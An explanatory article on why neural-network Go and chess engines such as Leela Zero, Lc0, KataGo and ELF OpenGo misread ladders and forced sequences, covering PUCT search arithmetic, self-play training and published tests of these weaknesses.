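# Tactical blind spots in neural-network Go and chess engines: ladders, forced sequences and perpetual check

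## How Leela Zero and Lc0 choose a move

Leela Zero, which plays Go, and Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), which plays chess, are free programs that choose moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Programs of this type beat the strongest human players in games without a handicap. Yet several have misread the ladder, a zigzag chase across the Go board that beginners learn early, and Lc0 has overlooked forced sequences of moves.

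### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines each way. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move. Its owner must usually add a stone that gains liberties, capture enemy stones nearby, or give the group up. At the end, each side counts the points it occupies or surrounds. White moves second and receives compensation that typically includes half a point, which prevents ties.

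In chess, a check is an attack on the king. The player in check must respond at once and often has only one or two legal moves, which is why so many forced sequences consist of checks. A check with no legal answer is checkmate and ends the game. Draws are common, and some result from repeated positions.

### Policy and value

At the centre of each engine is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, set the pattern for Lc0. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write its network as

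(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ stands for the weights, p is a list of probabilities and v is a single number.

The list p, called the policy, gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play. A move's probability is called its prior. The number v, called the value, is an estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). In Go, a value of 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning. The value is more ambiguous in chess, where 0 can mean a dead draw or a wild position in which both sides have equal chances.

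According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, AlphaZero and Lc0 use one "body" of layers that feeds two "heads", one for the policy and one for the value, whereas the original AlphaGo used two unconnected networks. AlphaZero's Go network receives the stones of the last few positions and the colour to move. It is not given liberties, so its layers have to compute them from the stones.

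The network alone does not read ahead. It takes in the position, performs a fixed amount of computation, and outputs p and v. These outputs are enough for strong play, but any errors in them remain until the search corrects them.

### One playout, from the root to a new position and back

The search builds a tree. Its root is the position on the board, each branch is a move, and each further position hangs from the move that leads to it. The tree grows by one position at a time, and each such step is a playout. (Chess players usually say "node", and some Go papers "visit".)

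When a search has been running for a while on a Go position with Black to move, a new playout starts at the root and computes a score for every black move, using a rule described in the next part of this section. It follows the move with the highest score, then does the same for White. It continues down the tree this way, alternating between Black and White, until the highest-scoring move leads to a position that is not in the tree yet. The search adds this position and runs the network on it once. The policy output gives the priors for the moves from there, which are used if a later playout reaches the position, and the value output gives an evaluation of the position.

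The engine then passes the new value back up the path. For each move on the path, it adds one to the playout count and includes the value in the move's average. The value changes sign at each step because what is good for Black is bad for White. If one of Black's moves had an average of 0.10 after nine playouts, and the tenth returns 0.60 for Black, the average becomes 0.15. When time or the playout budget runs out, the engine plays the root move with the most playouts.

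The method is still called Monte Carlo tree search because older Go programs judged a new position by playing games from it to the end, largely at random. The network's value has replaced those sampled games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes this change as a move from sampling to generalising.

Each playout adds one position, so the search needs at least sixty playouts to reach the end of a forced sequence of sixty moves, even if every playout follows the right line. Usually some explore side lines, and the count is higher. The search may need far fewer if the network's evaluation is already correct halfway along. Otherwise, it must put dozens of playouts into the line while the evaluation is still bad.

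### The PUCT rule and the price of a low prior

How many playouts a move attracts depends on the rule for choosing among moves. Its name, PUCT, is short for "predictor plus upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At every position on its way down, the playout takes the move with the largest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has examined after the move, and P is the move's prior. N is the number of playouts that have gone from the current position to any of its moves, n is the number that went to this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the engine KataGo, gives the same formula with c = 1.1.

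The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with few playouts. It grows when other moves get playouts, because N rises and n does not, and shrinks when the move itself gets one. It is also proportional to the prior, so the search takes longer to try a move to which the policy gives a low probability.

A move with no playouts has no Q, so the programmer must supply a substitute. KataGo and Leela Zero use the value of the position before the move, minus an amount that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. KataGo subtracts 0.2 times the square root of that total. For example, once the search has tried moves that together hold 81% of the prior, each untried move starts 0.18 below the value of the position before the move.

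Suppose c is 1.5 and a move looks 0.3 worse than the best one, which in Go is a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of winning. If we ignore the best move's own bonus, the search turns to the weaker-looking move as soon as that move's bonus reaches 0.3. With a prior of 0.06 and no playouts yet, the bonus is 1.5 × 0.06 × √N, or 0.09 √N, which reaches 0.3 at about N = 11. After 59 playouts (n = 59), the bonus has fallen to 0.0015 √N, so the move doesn't get its sixtieth until N is near 40,000. With a prior of 0.001, the bonus is 0.0015 √N from the start, so the move doesn't get even its first playout until N is near 40,000.

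With these settings, the k-th playout comes at about N = (0.2 k / P)². The table below gives N for three priors.

| Prior | First playout | Tenth playout | Sixtieth playout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 11 | 1,100 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 40,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 4 million | 144 million |

Because of the square, a prior ten times smaller costs a hundred times as much search.

These figures are approximate and leave out the best move's own bonus, which matters while N is small. With that bonus included, a move with a prior of 0.06 gets its first playout somewhere between N = 25 and N = 35, while the entries of 40,000 hardly change. A smaller c delays the first playout. With KataGo's value of 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first playout near N = 74,000.

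A more important assumption is that the move keeps looking 0.3 worse throughout. This is often false, because if the first playout reaches a position that the network rates highly, Q jumps and the search gives the move many more playouts. The assumption fits only moves whose merit shows at the end of a long forced line, when the network misjudges the positions along the way. Even after a playout finds the win, the average rises slowly. If fifty-nine playouts return −0.3 on average and the sixtieth finds a certain win, worth +1, the average rises only to about −0.28. Raising it further takes more playouts, which will tend to follow the winning line.

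N counts only the playouts that pass through the position where the choice arises. An engine may spend 40,000 playouts on a move, but a position ten moves down the tree receives perhaps a few hundred of them. A decisive move with a low prior is therefore much less likely to be searched at that depth than at the root. Missing one such move anywhere in a sequence is enough for the engine to miss what follows it.

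### Self-play: where the priors come from

An engine of the AlphaZero type starts with random weights and learns its policy by playing against itself. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu, who wrote KataGo, explains that the network plays better with search than without it, so training it on moves chosen with search brings its own play closer to that level. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games.

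Each position from these games carries two lessons. For the policy, the target is the share of playouts that each move received in the search, a list written π. For the value, the target is the final result z of the game, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first part is smallest when the value predicts the result, and the second when the policy matches the distribution of playouts. AlphaZero used 800 playouts a move for this and went through 21 million games of Go and 44 million of chess.

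The policy therefore learns to copy the search that it also steers. This circularity is harmless as long as the search detects the policy's errors. In the earlier example, a move has a prior of 0.001 and looks 0.3 worse than the best move. After 800 playouts its bonus is only about 0.04, too small to close that gap, so it gets no playouts. Its training target is zero, which pushes the prior down further. Wu notes that when all moves have the same value, PUCT distributes playouts roughly in proportion to the priors. The target then repeats the existing policy, and the network learns nothing new from it.

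Developers add noise to counter this. At the root of a self-play search, KataGo mixes the network's priors with random numbers in a ratio of three to one. A move with a raw prior of 0.001 and a random share of 0.1 gets a prior of nearly 0.026, and by the arithmetic above its first playout comes at about N = 60. The noise applies only to the position on the board, so moves further down the tree keep their raw priors.

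The search may also drop a good move after a single playout. In informal tests, Wu saw this happen to good moves that the noise had brought up, because their first evaluation was poor. KataGo therefore guarantees every root move that has had one playout a minimum number of further playouts, which grows with the square root of the total number of playouts. It later removes these extra playouts from the training target, unless the move turned out to deserve them. This makes the search more likely to recognize a surprising good move at the root, but it will probably still miss a line whose value appears only after dozens of playouts.

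The value is difficult to train because a game of Go supplies a policy target at every recorded turn but only one result, which a blunder elsewhere on the board may have decided. To get more results for the same computing time, KataGo plays three turns out of four with a quick search of 100 to 200 playouts, and trains only on the remaining turns, which get 600 to 1,000. It also trains the network to predict who will own each point at the end, so that an error in judging one group produces a correction in that part of the board. Wu's experiments showed that both measures speed up learning. Still, all of these training searches use far fewer than 40,000 playouts, and the network cannot learn from a search what the search did not find.

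### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses an older method called alpha-beta search, which values a position by the best result the side to move can force against the best replies, without averaging. One refutation at the end of a line is therefore enough to change the evaluation of its first move, however good the positions in between looked. To save time, the search abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already found. Stockfish also looks deeper after checks, follows captures until the position is quiet before evaluating it, and discards some moves by rules of thumb that can be wrong. Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000. They nevertheless defended AlphaZero's averaging, because a network's occasional large errors tend to cancel in an average,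 while alpha-beta carries the largest of them up to the root. The two methods are now less different, because Stockfish evaluates positions with a small, fast network of its own. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, already considered such hybrids the state of the art and able to beat Lc0. On the best hardware Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions a second, and its developers rescore the training positions for version 19, released in 2026, with a strong Leela network. Stockfish can still misjudge a position. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, shows a game from April 2025 in which it evaluated its position as practically won, although Lc0 had a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break into and that people readily recognise.

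### The engines and their state in 2026

Leela Zero and Lc0 trace back to AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017 as the first of its Go programs to learn without any human games. AlphaZero followed within weeks and applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It played 100 chess games against a version of Stockfish from that period and lost none. DeepMind did not release either program, and other developers set out to build open-source versions.

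Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had earlier written conventional engines for Go and chess, released Leela Zero that same October. Its code contained little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and volunteers generated the self-play games on their home computers. The last release dates from April 2019, and training stopped in 2021, but the many saved networks still make Leela Zero convenient to study.

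ELF OpenGo was Facebook's replication. The company ran about 2,000 graphics processors for two weeks, chose a final model and published it. The research project had a definite end and is no longer in development.

KataGo first appeared in February 2019. Wu built it while working at the trading firm Jane Street, and its main early run overtook ELF's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 processors, by Wu's estimate with a fiftieth of the computation. Since November 2020 volunteers have carried the training on. The project is very much alive: on its training site KataGo lists more than 95 million training games and a new 40-block network from April 2026. (A block is one repeated unit of layers, and a 40-block network has forty in a row.)

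That network, like all earlier ones in KataGo's main run, is convolutional, meaning that most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points. In the summer of 2026 KataGo added transformer networks, which use the design behind today's large language models. A single transformer layer can combine information from any points on the board. AI Sensei, a website that analyses Go games, reports stronger analysis at the same number of playouts and "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its customer announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The announcement gives no figures and is weak evidence about any particular tactic.

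KataGo is stronger than people in even games, but in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, beat it by two games to one with a handicap. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at around 17 points, a large margin at this level. In even games, according to the same report, Lee Sedol lost 1–4 to AI in 2016 and Ke Jie lost 0–3 the year after.

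Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the adaptation of Leela Zero's code to chess as Lc0. The first version came out in January 2018, and volunteers again supplied the games. Its early networks were convolutional and grew from 6 blocks to 20, while the current ones are transformers. In December 2025, peter mentioned recent work with the BT5 network in the TalkChess forum thread *Re*. The network's file name, 1024x15x32h, is consistent with a transformer that has 15 layers and 32 attention heads, the parts that relate one square to another. Lc0 is still being developed and had a stable release in November 2025. McShane reports that a version tuned to play without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, by 14 points to 2 in a series of online blitz games.

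## What counts as a tactical blind spot

A tactical blind spot is a kind of position in which an otherwise very strong engine misjudges a forced sequence at a known number of playouts. The error must recur in other positions of the same kind. The sequence need not be easy for people, since engines also miss lines that are hard for everyone.

### Forced lines, budgets and recurrence

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) say a player has a k-move winning strategy if they can force a win by their k-th move, however the opponent replies. A player whose move gives the opponent such a strategy has stepped into a level-k trap.

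A winning strategy in this sense can branch widely. If the defender has three replies at each turn, a five-move strategy contains 3⁴ = 81 lines to check. If the defender has only one reasonable reply each time, even a thirty-move strategy is a single line of 59 moves. People can follow a single line to great length, so the definition requires a forced sequence and not just the existence of a win.

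The prize need not be the game itself. In a later paper, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, call a position a soft trap if the opponent can force a large advantage, such as the win of a piece. They went through 50 complete grandmaster games and found at least one soft trap in 52% of them, judging by positions where a search eight half-moves deep disagreed strongly with a search of two. (A half-move is one turn by one side.)

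The definition includes the search budget because these searches approach the correct value if they run for long enough. Lc0 may miss a win at 800 playouts but find it at 80,000, and the result may also change from one saved network to the next. The statement "Lc0 misses this win" is therefore incomplete without the number of playouts and the network used.

Unlike an ordinary mistake, a blind spot recurs across similar positions. A network that evaluates millions of positions will get some of them badly wrong, so a single example, even a spectacular one, may be an ordinary mistake. If the error persists when the tester shifts the pattern or changes unrelated stones elsewhere on the board, the engine probably has a general difficulty with the pattern. There is no set number of examples that distinguishes a blind spot from a mistake. Strategic errors, such as a slightly bad pawn structure,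 don't count as tactical blind spots because no forced line exposes them.

Comparing an engine with people requires a separate test that specifies which people. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, point out that researchers have used the term "blind spots" for famous Go problems in which the best move has a prior of almost zero. Most human players would miss those moves too. Plaskett's puzzle, a chess problem, has also troubled both strong players and engines. Such cases can meet all three conditions for a blind spot, but they do not show that an engine fails where people succeed.

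### The horizon effect

Chess programs misjudged forced lines long before they used neural networks. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, gave the name "horizon effect" to errors that arise when a program's evaluation interacts badly with its rule for ending the search. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis, in which any human player can tell that black pawns are going to capture a white bishop on a4. The program searches only about three half-moves ahead. If White first makes a threat that Black has to answer, those two half-moves push the capture beyond the end of the search. The program then counts the bishop as saved, although White has only delayed the loss and may have given up something to do so.

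A search guided by PUCT has no fixed depth. It may follow one line for twenty moves and never try the second move of another. Its errors can therefore differ from those of a fixed-depth search, as experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues show. They tested UCT, an ancestor of PUCT search that had no network and judged positions by random play, on chess positions with traps of known depth. UCT recognised a level-3 trap but usually failed at levels 5 and 7, even when they started it inside the trap and let it examine ten times as many positions as a full-width search needed to find the win. The correct value for the trapped side was −1, but UCT's estimate stayed above −0.15. Yet UCT searched deep enough. With the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its effort on positions deeper than the winning line, some of them twenty half-moves down.

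These results come from a handful of positions, and a modern network evaluates far better than random play, but they show that a search can miss a short refutation even when it reads well beyond that depth. The two kinds of error are harder to tell apart in very long sequences, which this definition also covers. An engine that runs out of playouts before the end of a sixty-move line relies on an evaluation made partway through, much as Berliner's program did.

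### Errors of the bare network and errors that survive search

With one playout, an engine plays the move its policy network rates highest. Any error it makes then comes from the network alone, and a short search usually corrects it. An error that remains after thousands of playouts matters more in practice. Reports of blind spots often don't specify which kind of error they describe.

Lan and colleagues measured the difference in Go, though with positions they had altered to fool the engine. They took recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones, mostly inside territory one player already controlled. They used KataGo, with its 40-block network and 800 playouts, to judge the positions. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances by no more than ten percentage points. The attack succeeded if the target engine chose a good move in the original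 position but, after the change, chose one that lowered its winning chances by at least fifty percentage points.

In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1. KataGo finds the move in the original position. When two irrelevant stones are added, KataGo with 50 playouts saves four black stones elsewhere instead. The added stones make the prior of E1 so small that the search does not reveal how good the move is.

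The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which the attack found at least one such position for KataGo.

| KataGo's playouts | One added stone | Up to two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

A very short search gave no protection. The drop between 25 and 50 playouts suggests that longer searches would protect better, but the comparison stops at 50, and KataGo normally uses far more.

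Lan and colleagues also showed 100 of their examples to three amateur players. In 90% of cases, the amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised all the bad moves chosen by a network without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. Longer searches therefore tend to leave errors that are harder for people to recognise.

Most of the positions found by Lan and colleagues' attack are not tactical blind spots. The attack requires the engine to play well in the original position, which looks almost the same to a person, so the error does not recur even in a very similar position. Such errors are also rare. Against KataGo's policy network without search, the attack had to examine about 128,000 positions per game on average. But the scattered failures may share a cause. Lan and colleagues noticed that the networks relied too heavily on the most recent move.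 When they averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of the same position with the moves in a different order, the attack's success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%.

A position can count as a blind spot even if it arises from a deliberate attack on the engine. The cyclic attack on KataGo, for instance, came from a program trained to beat it, but it uses legal moves to reach a recurring kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

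### The queen blunder against Andrew Tang

In April 2018 the American grandmaster Andrew Tang played 44 fast games against an early Lc0 network on Lichess. Tang won one and drew six, two of them by perpetual check. In the game Tang won, each side had 15 seconds. On move 16 Lc0, playing Black, captured on d4 with its queen. White's bishop gave check on h7, which opened a line from the white queen to the black one. Black had to answer the check and took the bishop, and White took the queen. Tang had 10.3 seconds left at that point and delivered checkmate 50 moves later with 1.4 seconds left.

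The organisers examined the engine's output afterwards. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, the network gave the queen's capture about 90% and the bishop check, as White's reply, about 10%. Lc0 had spent less than 0.1 seconds on the move, and the organisers estimated that 0.25 seconds would have been enough to avoid the blunder.

The line is forced, and any club player would find it. The other conditions are harder to establish, because the search budget is known only as a time, not as a number of playouts, and nobody reported testing the network on similar positions. The priors also make a lasting blind spot unlikely. Under the assumptions of the earlier PUCT example, a reply with a prior of 0.1 gets its first playout after roughly 12 to 17 playouts have passed through the position, and the queen is won only two half-moves later. Lc0's settings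 in 2018 need not have matched those assumptions, but the result fits the organisers' estimate. The network made this error with almost no search, under extreme time pressure, and a little more search would probably have removed it.

### Contradictory evaluations and the word "superhuman"

One game is weak evidence of how often Lc0 errs at larger search budgets. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) counted errors without needing the correct evaluation of any position. They compared pairs of positions that must have the same, or very nearly the same, value. If Lc0 gives the two positions clearly different values, at least one of those values is wrong.

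Two of the four checks compare a position's value before and after one move. When a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change the value. The value also should not change much after the move that the engine itself recommends. The other two checks use symmetry. One swaps the players' set-ups, and the other rotates or reflects a board without pawns or castling rights. Each check used 400,000 positions from master-level games, except for the rotations and reflections, which needed 200,000 artificial positions. Lc0 had 400 playouts per position. The columns show how often the two values differed by more than the stated amount, on the scale from −1 to +1.

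| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged set-ups | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The rates for rotation and reflection are somewhat inflated, because each position went through seven transformations and only the largest disagreement counted. The checks that track evaluations during play are more relevant to blind spots, since an engine that misjudges a forced line should change its evaluation as the line unfolds. In one position from a master game, Lc0 recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chances at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force mate.

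More search helped. For recommended moves, the share of differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% with one playout to 0.5% with 100, then more slowly to 0.2% with 400, 0.06% with 1,600 and 0.03% with 3,200.

In an online discussion of the study, a chess player objected that nobody had shown Lc0 to be superhuman at such search budgets, and that the study had handicapped the engine and then blamed it for the resulting errors. When the critic ran Lc0, it needed about 12,000 playouts, which took a few seconds, to find the winning move in both versions of one of the mirrored examples. The critic added that Lc0 gives precise evaluations only for moves that are serious candidates.

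In reply, the researchers cited Meloni (2021). *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* put Lc0 above 2,200 rating points with a single playout, about the level of a human master, and near 3,000 with 100 playouts, enough to beat any human. The conversion to the human scale is indirect, because it relies on Fruit, an older engine whose rating on a Swedish list is ultimately based on games between computers and people. Still, the margin at several hundred playouts is wide, and the researchers had used a later network. The critic eventually agreed that Lc0 is almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of playouts.

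The researchers were right about playing strength, but the objection about persistence still holds. An engine can beat every human at 400 playouts and still make errors at that budget that a few more seconds of search would remove. Those errors count as blind spots as long as the claim specifies the search budget.

It is less clear whether the contradictions recur in similar positions, because Fluri and colleagues did not sort them by tactical pattern. In one experiment, they started with a random population of pawnless positions, kept those with the largest contradictions, and altered and recombined them over 20 generations. At 1,600 playouts, this raised the share of differences above 0.5 from 0.05% with random generation to between 0.2% and 0.5%. The errors therefore seem to cluster, although some of the new positions may be near copies of one another.

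It is also unclear how many of the contradictions would last. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) followed similar pairs to greater depths in Stockfish. In one pair the evaluations agreed at depth 19, differed by more than a pawn at depth 20, and agreed again at depth 21. The researchers traced most such differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. They then had it search 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every case the contradictions stopped permanently beyond some depth. This result does not carry over directly to Lc0, which searches differently. Fluri and colleagues stopped at 3,200 playouts.

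## Ladders in Go and the engines that misread them

The Australian amateur xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested seven Leela Zero networks on the position below, the lower left corner of a full board. X is a black stone and O is a white one. The numbers mark the first nine moves of a ladder, and White plays the odd-numbered ones. Go players letter the columns from left to right and skip the letter I.

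```
8  . . . . . . . . . .
7  . . . . . . 7 . . .
6  . . . . . 3 6 8 9 .
5  . . X O O 2 4 5 . .
4  . . X X O X 1 . . .
3  . . . O X O . . . .
2  . . . X X O . . . .
1  . . . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H J K
```

### Why every move is forced

At the start, the black stone on F4 has two liberties, G4 and F5. White plays G4, which puts it in atari, and Black runs to F5. The two black stones now have two liberties, F6 and G5, and White must take F6 at once or the group gets away. Black then has to run to G5, where the group again has exactly two liberties. If White took G5 instead, Black would run to F6 and have three, and White's next move could not give atari.

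The same shape repeats every four moves, one point further up and to the right. If the upper right of the board is empty, the chase ends at the right edge. Black's last stone is at T17, and White captures 27 stones on move 53.

Now suppose a black stone already stands on Q16, ten columns and twelve rows from F4. On move 42, Black plays Q15 and connects to that stone, which gives the group four liberties and ends the chase. A stone with this effect is called a ladder breaker.

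Either side can lose heavily by misreading a ladder. If Black runs in a ladder that works, every step adds a stone to a group that White will capture. If White chases in a ladder that fails, White is left with two strings of disconnected stones around a black group that has escaped. A black move at G8, for instance, would leave the white stones on G7 and H8 with one liberty each, and White could save only one of them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call an attacker in this situation "disastrously overextended". Less obvious mistakes are also possible, such as Black giving up a stone that could have escaped or White passing up a capture.

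### Following the diagonal, or building the line

People rarely read out all 42 moves. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn explained that players can judge most ladders by a "rule of six", which refers to six neighbouring diagonals. The fleeing stones fill two of them, the pursuing stones fill one on each side, and a breaker can also stand one line further out on either side. The player looks along this strip from the start of the ladder. If the first stone on it belongs to the fleeing side, the group usually escapes. If it belongs to the attacker, or if the strip is empty, the group usually dies. Several stones in the strip can complicate matters. A British 4-dan amateur in the same thread did not know the rule, so some strong players evidently do read ladders out, which is manageable because the line hardly branches.

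A tree search has to build a ladder sequence one position at a time, and xela estimates that a ladder across the whole board takes about 60 moves. Facebook AI (2019), announcing a retrained version of ELF OpenGo, explained that this is hard because the probability of picking every correct move in a long sequence is low, even if each one has a high probability.

PUCT doesn't draw its moves at random, but a version of the argument still applies while all moves look equally good, because the playouts then roughly follow the priors. Suppose that the correct move has the prior p at every turn of the ladder. Of the playouts that arrive at a new position, the first adds it to the tree, and a share p of the rest continues along the ladder. The number of playouts the search needs to reach move 42 is then about

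N = (p⁻⁴² − 1) / (1 − p)

This comes to about 150 playouts with p = 0.95, about 825 with p = 0.9, and nearly 59,000 with p = 0.8. A modest drop in p at each step is therefore enough to put an easy ladder out of reach for most searches. Real searches depart from the formula once the network's values begin to favour one move. That helps if the values are right, but if the network wrongly evaluates the chase as hopeless for Black after ten moves, the search shifts to other moves before it reaches the breaker.

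The tree also stores its results by position, so an engine that has read a ladder to the end in one variation must read it again in the next, even if the two differ only by an irrelevant exchange of moves on the other side of the board. A person rereads a ladder only when a new stone lands near its path. As xela points out, an engine that solves a ladder on the actual board in 20 playouts may still misjudge the same ladder a few moves into a variation, because that position gets too few playouts.

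### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

The original AlphaGo received information about ladders as part of its input. DeepMind removed it for AlphaGo Zero, whose network had to learn everything from the stones. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only "much later in training" than many other elements of the game. They don't give the hour or an error rate, but they describe a practice game from hour 19 of the three-day training run as already showing the fundamentals of life and death.

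Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report more systematic measurements of their engine in *ELF OpenGo*. They first matched an early version, the "prototype", against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jin-seo. ELF had up to 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts, and the professionals had no time limit. ELF won all twenty games. In some games its value estimate dropped abruptly, which the researchers attributed to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage at these points but could not hold it to the end.

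To study the problem, Tian and colleagues let the prototype play on CGOS, an internet server for Go programs, and collected 100 games with ladders. They took the position that decided the ladder in each game and added its rotations and mirror images, for a total of 800 positions. They then tested networks saved during their main training run, in which a new 20-block network learned from about 20 million self-play games. For each saved network, they counted how often ELF chose a mistaken move with 1,600 playouts per move and with 6,400.

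The paper plots the mistake rates without giving percentages. Ladder play fluctuated considerably. It improved while the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, stayed constant. The researchers cut this rate tenfold after 500,000 training steps and again after a million, and each time ladder play got worse before it recovered. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 playouts generally reduced the mistakes, but some remained even late in training. Tian and colleagues conclude that the network never fully mastered ladders, although it ended up stronger than the prototype that had beaten the professionals.

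ELF's misreading of ladders meets every condition for a tactical blind spot. The test positions come from games that a ladder decided, so the curves do not measure how often ELF misreads ladders in ordinary play. The test also stops at 6,400 playouts, less than a tenth of what ELF used in its games against the professionals, but the drops in value during those games suggest that the extra playouts did not remove the weakness.

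Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are badly suited to ladders and memorise particular situations instead. Facebook AI adds that ELF probably needs extra training for each extra length of ladder. Sorting the mistakes by ladder length would easily test this, but neither publication includes this check. Facebook AI also writes that AlphaZero, like ELF, never fully mastered ladders. This is a stronger claim than the one in DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero, which reports that the engine learned them late.

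### Leela Zero's opposite tendency

Most of the evidence on Leela Zero comes from players' observations. In xela's thread, the British amateur Uberdude recalled that around network 157, which had 15 blocks, Leela Zero tended to evaluate ladders as if they worked, while ELF tended to evaluate them as if they failed. Another player complained that a common corner opening was enough to lure Leela Zero into a bad ladder.

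In MikeKyle's thread, moha suggested why Leela Zero's tendency might be useful. The policy only has to propose moves worth searching, so if it gives every ladder a high prior, the search will examine them all and play only the ones that work. This succeeds for ladders in or near the current position, but those deeper in the tree get too few playouts. However, moha also saw a problem with the idea, because the policy trains on the moves the search ends up preferring and so should learn to favour only working ladders.

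These are impressions from strong amateurs, and nobody in the two threads counted errors of each kind. The description of ELF also fits poorly with a game shown by Tian and colleagues, in which ELF, playing Black, continued a ladder across the board because it wrongly expected to gain from it. ELF may still have tended to avoid ladders, but it evidently did not do so consistently.

### KataGo's ladder input

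KataGo uses conventional code, rather than the network, to read out ladders, and passes the result to the network as part of its input. Wu writes that four of the 18 grids that represent the board hold this information. Three mark the stones that a ladder could capture, one each for the current position, the position one turn ago and the position two turns ago. The fourth marks every move that would catch enemy stones in a ladder. In the diagram above, the fourth grid would mark G4 if the upper right were empty, but not if Black had a stone on Q16.

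The network receives these grids for every position it evaluates, including those deep in the tree, so the search doesn't have to use 42 playouts to find that a ladder fails, or repeat the work in the next variation. Occasionally, though, it is right to chase a group through a broken ladder, because the forcing moves along the way help to kill another group on the far side. A network that has learned from these grids to reject broken ladders gives the chase a lower prior, and the search takes longer to find that it works. Such positions are far rarer than ordinary ladders, so the grids still make the engine stronger overall.

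It is hard to say how much the ladder input contributes. Wu trained a version of KataGo without its Go-specific inputs or two small endgame optimisations, and it needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. This figure covers ladders, liberties and several other features together, and it measures playing strength, not mistakes in ladders.

Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on conversations with Wu, say that the ladder input has solved the problem in KataGo, but that other engines still misread ladders even with thousands of playouts a move. They also say that programmers can write such a module only for a known weakness, and that some weaknesses would be too difficult to handle this way.

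sunshower (2021), in *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, reported a case that seems to contradict the claim. The position came from a game about six months earlier, in which KataGo played Black against Leela Zero. In December 2021 KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network still chose a losing move there after more than 500,000 playouts. An older 40-block network, the last one from before volunteers took over the training, handled the ladder without trouble. sunshower wondered whether further training might introduce new blind spots.

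The losing move depends on a ladder that arises a few moves later and does not work. Wu replied that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic involving a ladder breaker, which he called "not exactly a blind spot". He said he would see whether the position could be used for training.

KataGo's ladder input shows only whether an unbroken series of ataris captures certain stones in the current position. If a player can first prepare a breaker with a threat elsewhere, the network and the search must find that themselves, and in this position half a million playouts were not enough. The claim that the input solved ladders is therefore plausible for plain ladders, but too broad if it includes the tactics that surround them.

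The report is weaker evidence that KataGo's ladder play had declined. sunshower noticed the position because a newer network failed in it. An older network that made as many errors in other positions would probably look better on this one. A fair comparison would need a set of ladders chosen without regard to either network's moves. Nobody in the thread tested similar positions either. The error lasted through half a year of new networks, but Wu's description of it as a misreading is reasonable on this evidence.

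### Life-and-death problems and proof

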